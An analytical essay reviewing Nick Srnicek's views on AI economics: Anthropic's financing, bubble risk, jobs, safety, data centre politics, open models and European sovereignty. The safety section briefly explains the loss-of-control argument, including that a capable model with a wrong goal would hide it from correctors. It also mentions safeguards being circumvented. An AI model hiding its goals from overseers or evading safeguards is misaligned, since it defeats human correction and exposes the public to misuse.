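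The big companies also help Anthropic to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy racks of Google's TPUs. This company leases the racks to Anthropic for five years and repays the investors from the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors charge 5.75 percent interest on most of that $30 billion, and 8.5 percent on the other $4.5 billion, which has no such protection and ranks lower for repayment. Google gives similar support to the loans for five data centres. These terms support what Srnicek said about money, since lenders charge a young company less when an established one backs it. But some investors lent to Anthropic without that protection, so it could raise at least part of the money on its own.

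Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic. Zinner reports that in the spring of 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on certain conditions, while Amazon bought about $5 billion and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more. In June, Fortune (2026) named them as the early investors with the most to gain when Anthropic, by then valued at $965 billion, sells shares to the public. If Claude takes customers from Gemini, Google gets some of the money back because it rents computing capacity to Anthropic and owns part of the company.

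Google and Amazon do not control Anthropic, however. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders will jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will choose a majority of the directors. Most of the business partners' shares carry no vote. This is almost the opposite of "control without ownership", because Google and Amazon own part of the company but have to rely on their contracts for influence.

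The cloud companies also bring Anthropic customers. Their online marketplaces accounted for 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). But the cloud companies have come to depend on Anthropic too. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19 percent of the contracted business that Amazon's cloud division has yet to deliver.

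Anthropic has also become better able to pay for compute and infrastructure. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on them. By the third quarter of 2026 this had fallen to 58 percent of revenue, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Srnicek was right that AI has not toppled the incumbents. But Anthropic has one of the best models, a value of nearly a trillion dollars and founders who control the votes, so it looks more like a new member of Big Tech than a dependent competitor.

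### The bubble

Srnicek told The Blockchain Socialist that AI was a transformative technology and here to stay. But he doubted that companies would build all the compute they had announced, and he thought the boom might be a bubble. He found OpenAI's spending commitments the most doubtful. AI could still outlast a bubble, just as Britain kept its railways after investors lost fortunes on them in the 1840s.

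In Srnicek's account, AI needed more money than venture capital could supply, so funding came from private lenders, sovereign wealth funds and the revenues of Big Tech. This funding let AI companies charge less than their services cost to provide. He expected these subsidies to end. Free versions would then carry advertisements, as Spotify's does, and people who wanted more would pay for it. He thought Anthropic's higher prices were an early sign of this change. They also pointed to a shortage of compute rather than a glut of data centres, though a glut could still follow if demand grew more slowly than construction.

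Ben Wray opens his review of the book, *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (Jacobin, 2026), with questions, including whether the bubble will burst, and notes that Srnicek does not answer them directly. Srnicek's stated aim was instead to "offer a map of the terrain in which we must fight". Wray has no doubt that a crisis is coming, and cites one estimate that the AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble. But he thinks a crisis is very unlikely to bring down Big Tech, because the companies' market position is so strong and so much digital infrastructure depends on them.

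A crisis could even help the largest companies, as Anthropic's contracts show. Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, while most of its bills stay the same. If demand fell, it would run short of money long before Google, which could rely on advertising revenue and take over Anthropic's customers and staff. Google would still lose a tenant and some of the value of its shares, and it would have to honour its guarantees.

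Shares in AI companies fell in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that many investors had come to share some of Srnicek's doubts. But his claim was about construction, which share prices measure only indirectly. In August, Epoch AI had concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to hold back compute in the near term. In late October, Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was arriving later than planned, not that it had been cancelled. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing again. Its total compute commitments had risen to $900.9 billion, with about half to come before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

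## 2025 and 2026: jobs, dangerous uses of AI and public policy

Srnicek expected AI to change working life whether or not the boom was a bubble. In 2015 he usually began by discussing machines taking jobs, but ten years later he gave more attention to people who keep theirs. According to the notes to Extrapolate's *AI, Capitalism and the Future of Work*, a podcast episode released on 10 December 2025, he expected that, unless politics changed, there would be more surveillance, less secure work and harsher exploitation rather than total job loss. The undated notes to Looks Like New's interview *What is the future of digital capitalism?* attribute much the same view to him and add management by algorithm.

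### Keystrokes and the four-day week

He gave The Blockchain Socialist a new example in April 2026. Meta was installing software on its American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. According to internal memos quoted in Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta wanted to build AI agents that carry out work tasks on their own. Srnicek said that such recordings are exactly what a company needs to train an agent to replace the people it records. The web has plenty of finished documents but few records of the steps people took to produce them.

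He thought workplace struggles over this would become prominent within a year. The timing matters because of Danaher's point about strikes. Employees who refuse to be recorded have leverage while the company still needs them, but little once the agent can do their jobs.

The podcast's host half-jokingly proposed sharing the gains by shrinking the working week whenever the head of an AI company promises a rise in productivity. The week would shrink by the same percentage, so a 20 percent gain would free one day in five. Srnicek agreed that such ideas belonged in the debate, which is mostly about which jobs will remain. The arithmetic is slightly wrong, however, because someone who produces 20 percent more per day needs 5/1.2 = 4.17 days to match the old week's output. A full day off requires a 25 percent gain. If weekly pay stays the same, workers get the whole gain as free time and the employer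 gets none of it, so few employers would offer this without a law or a strong union.

### A permanent underclass?

The host also asked about a fear common among people who follow AI closely, that it will make most people's labour worthless and leave anyone who isn't rich by then, and their children, in a permanent underclass. Srnicek understood the fear, because programmers had changed how they worked within a few months and it was natural to imagine the same happening in every office. He noticed that people who ran 20 AI agents at once to avoid the underclass were busier than ever.

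But he thought they were wrong, because AI would spread through the economy more slowly than they assumed. He said the left should ask how to stop such a class from forming rather than how to get rich before it does.

AI's abilities have grown quickly. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, in the results published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent. Most projects still fail, and a freelance project is easier to hand over to AI than a job that depends on colleagues and changing instructions. Still, people who extrapolated from the models' abilities had good reason to expect large changes.

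Srnicek's claim was about how fast employers would use these abilities, and the evidence on that is more favorable to him. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, studied American payroll records up to June 2026 and found no loss of jobs across the whole economy. Young workers are the exception. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in less exposed occupations. If both groups started at 100, the exposed group is now at 89 and the other at 110, a gap of 19 percent. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

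Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

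The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, which is a problem for Srnicek's reply. The researchers found rising employment among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. A graduate who never gets a first job cannot acquire that knowledge, and may still lack it at 35. An underclass could therefore form gradually, without mass layoffs, and the slow pace would make it harder to notice. Payroll records do not show how closely an employer watches its staff, so these figures do little to test his other forecast, of closer surveillance and harder work.

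Srnicek suggested that the fear seemed more American than Chinese because people in San Francisco see a sharp class divide every day and may expect the future to look like that, whereas many people in China have watched their lives improve for decades. He doubted that Chinese optimism would last, because growth was slowing and even workers in their forties were struggling to find jobs.

### AI safety

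Srnicek said he was put off AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing serious harm, for a long time because he disliked the people associated with it on political and aesthetic grounds. He now thinks the left has to take part in the debate because it cannot change the debate's direction from outside.

Srnicek remains fairly unworried about a superhuman AI taking over the world, an idea he had also dismissed in 2017. This time he gave the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. He said such scenarios rest on assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that are unlikely to hold in practice, but he did not say which assumptions he meant.

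Researchers who take loss of control seriously can make their case without the paperclip example. AI companies already use AI for part of the research that produces the next AI. As that part grows, models improve faster and people check less of the work. Developers have only imperfect ways of giving a model the goals they intend, and they could miss a flaw that then carries over into later models. A capable model with the wrong goal would also have a reason to hide it from anyone able to correct it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to an assessment, published by the evaluation group METR on 5 November 2026, of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. This acceleration can be measured, but it does not show that people will lose control. To reject the argument, Srnicek would need to say where he thinks it fails.

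He took other dangers very seriously. AI could help people attack the computers that run critical infrastructure, or design a virus that kills many people and perhaps threatens humanity. He expected the biological danger to become prominent within a year or two, though he stressed that this was not his field. He wanted international supervision, and did not think such decisions should depend on the goodwill of company heads such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

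At present they largely do. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos. Anthropic designs the safeguards and decides who qualifies, but governments can also intervene. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi reports that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw an earlier version of Fable three days after its release, after someone found a way around the safeguards. Srnicek had in mind a standing international body, whereas this was one government reacting to one incident.

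### Bans and bargaining power

Some on the left would rather ban AI altogether. Srnicek called most such efforts "political non-starters", because competing companies and countries would all have to agree. The same rivalry is an obstacle to international supervision, which he considered essential but admitted was far off. Supervision would restrict companies and countries less than a ban, since they could keep building and selling AI, but he did not explain what might lead them to accept it.

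He did not think protests would stop the building of data centres either, but he valued them because they let local governments set conditions. Towns and regions used to compete for these projects with tax breaks and cheap energy, whatever the effect on local electricity prices. Now that residents object, a local government can demand that electricity prices do not rise, that the company upgrades the grid and builds some renewable power, and that it pays its taxes in full.

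His example was Maine, which he believed had just passed a law against data centres. He said it would make no difference to the large companies, because they would build in Texas. The bill never became law. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the legislature passed it on 14 April 2026, and that it would have blocked new data centres of 20 megawatts or more only until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. She objected that it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). Budion's *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto* (2026) reports that the House then voted 72 to 65 for the bill, 20 votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

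The outcome on tax breaks supports Srnicek better than his own account does. Mills vetoed the moratorium the campaign wanted, but on the same day she signed another bill that excludes data centres from the state's tax incentives for business, according to the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

But Texas is also a problem for the bargaining argument. If a company can easily build elsewhere, a state that asks for too much loses the project. Local demands work best when many places make them at once, and this may be happening. Ryan (2026), in *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, lists similar proposals in New York, Georgia and South Carolina. Even then, a town like Jay has little bargaining power, because it needs the investment more than the company needs the town.

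### Portability and shared standards

Srnicek also wanted rules that make it easier for users to switch AI companies. He proposed data portability, the right to take the information in a chatbot's profile of them to a competitor, so that these profiles don't tie people to one supplier. He admitted that this sounds like a technical matter nobody would care about, but he considered it central to preventing a concentration of power.

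Data portability could work better for chatbots than it has for social networks. A new chatbot can infer much of a person's profile from their old conversations, whereas someone who downloads their Facebook posts still cannot bring their friends to a new site. But a second company then holds those conversations, including any health questions and travel plans, so the right to move data would need to come with a right to have the first copy deleted.

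Interoperability means that products from different companies work together. Srnicek explains it to his students using the example of telephones, since a Vodafone customer in Britain can call a friend on EE or O2 without paying extra. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data, is something similar for AI. Anthropic created it and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation, which Srnicek took as a good sign. He warned that another standard might replace it, and that companies could still tie the software around their models to one supplier. He therefore also wanted open versions of that software, including the programs that let a model act as an agent.

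### Open models as a third choice

Common standards help only if there is another model to switch to. Srnicek valued open models partly because they limit prices. If Anthropic or OpenAI charges too much, a customer can run an open model instead. This does not keep prices very low, because the most capable open models need a cluster of expensive chips, but the customer can at least choose who supplies the chips.

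He also saw open models as an answer to the rivalry between the United States and China. According to the Extrapolate notes, he says the American strategy is to chase the best model and the Chinese strategy is to build AI into industry, logistics and government. He told The Blockchain Socialist that American allies mostly use American systems, while China offers cheaper models in Africa and Asia. He thought it dangerous to make countries choose between the two, because this feeds a race between great powers while many states are rearming. Public Seminar notes that OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google have all changed their policies since early 2024 to allow cooperation with the US military, so a country that picks an American supplier is also picking a company with military ties.

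His alternative was a shared store of open models and the software needed to run them. American, Chinese and European companies could all contribute, and any country or user could build a system from the parts. He thought digital sovereignty projects should be working on this.

The difficulty is finding someone to pay for the models. Srnicek pointed out that companies were already becoming less willing to release open models in 2026. Neither Meta nor Alibaba, whose Qwen series had been the most popular open one, had opened its newest model. Training costs were rising so steeply that giving the models away might no longer make financial sense. He put open models about six months behind the best closed ones and feared that the gap would widen. In late 2026 the best open models were Chinese and still some months behind, so the store would for now consist largely of what Chinese companies chose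 to release.

### Europe's three reasons

Srnicek gave three reasons for a country or region to want AI sovereignty. It would depend less on foreign suppliers, which Donald Trump or someone else might order to cut off access. It could more easily regulate the companies, because the EU, for example, has more power over a European firm than over an American one. It would also keep some of the profit at home. The withdrawal of Fable partly supports the first reason, since it showed that the US government can make a leading model unavailable within days.

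He thought the EU understood all this and was at last willing to spend money, but on too many things at once. It wanted huge computing centres to compete with OpenAI and Google, projects to apply AI in industry, and fully sovereign systems, and it had no clear idea which mattered most. He was especially doubtful about the race for the best model. Europe could spend $200 billion on a model that leads every ranking, he said, and three months later everyone would move to a better one. The host suggested models for Europe's smaller languages, but Srnicek expected the next general models to handle those well too.

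His criticism is fair, but his reasons do not support a single strategy either. A shared store of open models would protect Europe against being cut off from a model. It would do little to keep profits in Europe, because anyone could use the same models, and it would give the EU no new power over the American companies that most Europeans would probably go on using. It would also leave the other layers of the AI stack under foreign control. According to a Fortune commentary (2025), a European laboratory can keep its own model in a French data centre and still depend on American hardware and software.

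Governments could also spend a great deal on sovereignty without getting much of it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes companies selling "sovereign" clouds, data centres and language models, which risks letting the seller decide what the word means. Judged by Srnicek's reasons, a service is sovereign only in name if a foreign company can still switch it off, escape local rules and take the profit.

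### What open models make possible

Srnicek's hopes for open models conflict with his fears about dangerous ones. A company can refuse a suspicious request to a closed model, restrict who uses it, or withdraw it, as Anthropic had to do with Fable. Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can withdraw it, and users can train away its safeguards. Srnicek found it hard to imagine Mythos running on his phone, but thought it might happen one day, and that everyone having such a model would be "wild" for cybersecurity. He said he had no easy answer.

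The conflict remains even if open models lag only slightly behind closed ones. An open model has to be nearly as good as the best closed models to hold down their prices, and a model that good is nearly as useful to someone designing a virus. If the gap widens, as Srnicek feared, the public becomes safer from misuse but more dependent on a few companies. International supervision would not remove the conflict either. To guard against biological weapons, a supervisor would have to forbid the release of some models, probably including those that Srnicek's shared store would most need.

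Some of his programme avoids this problem. Portability, common standards and open software for connecting models to other tools make it easier to change suppliers, and none of them requires publishing a dangerous model. Governments could also jointly own a powerful model that people could use but not download, similar to the public cloud he once proposed for European researchers. This would give people an alternative to the large companies, but it would require the long-term spending on frontier models that he advised Europe against, and users would have to trust the governments that ran it.
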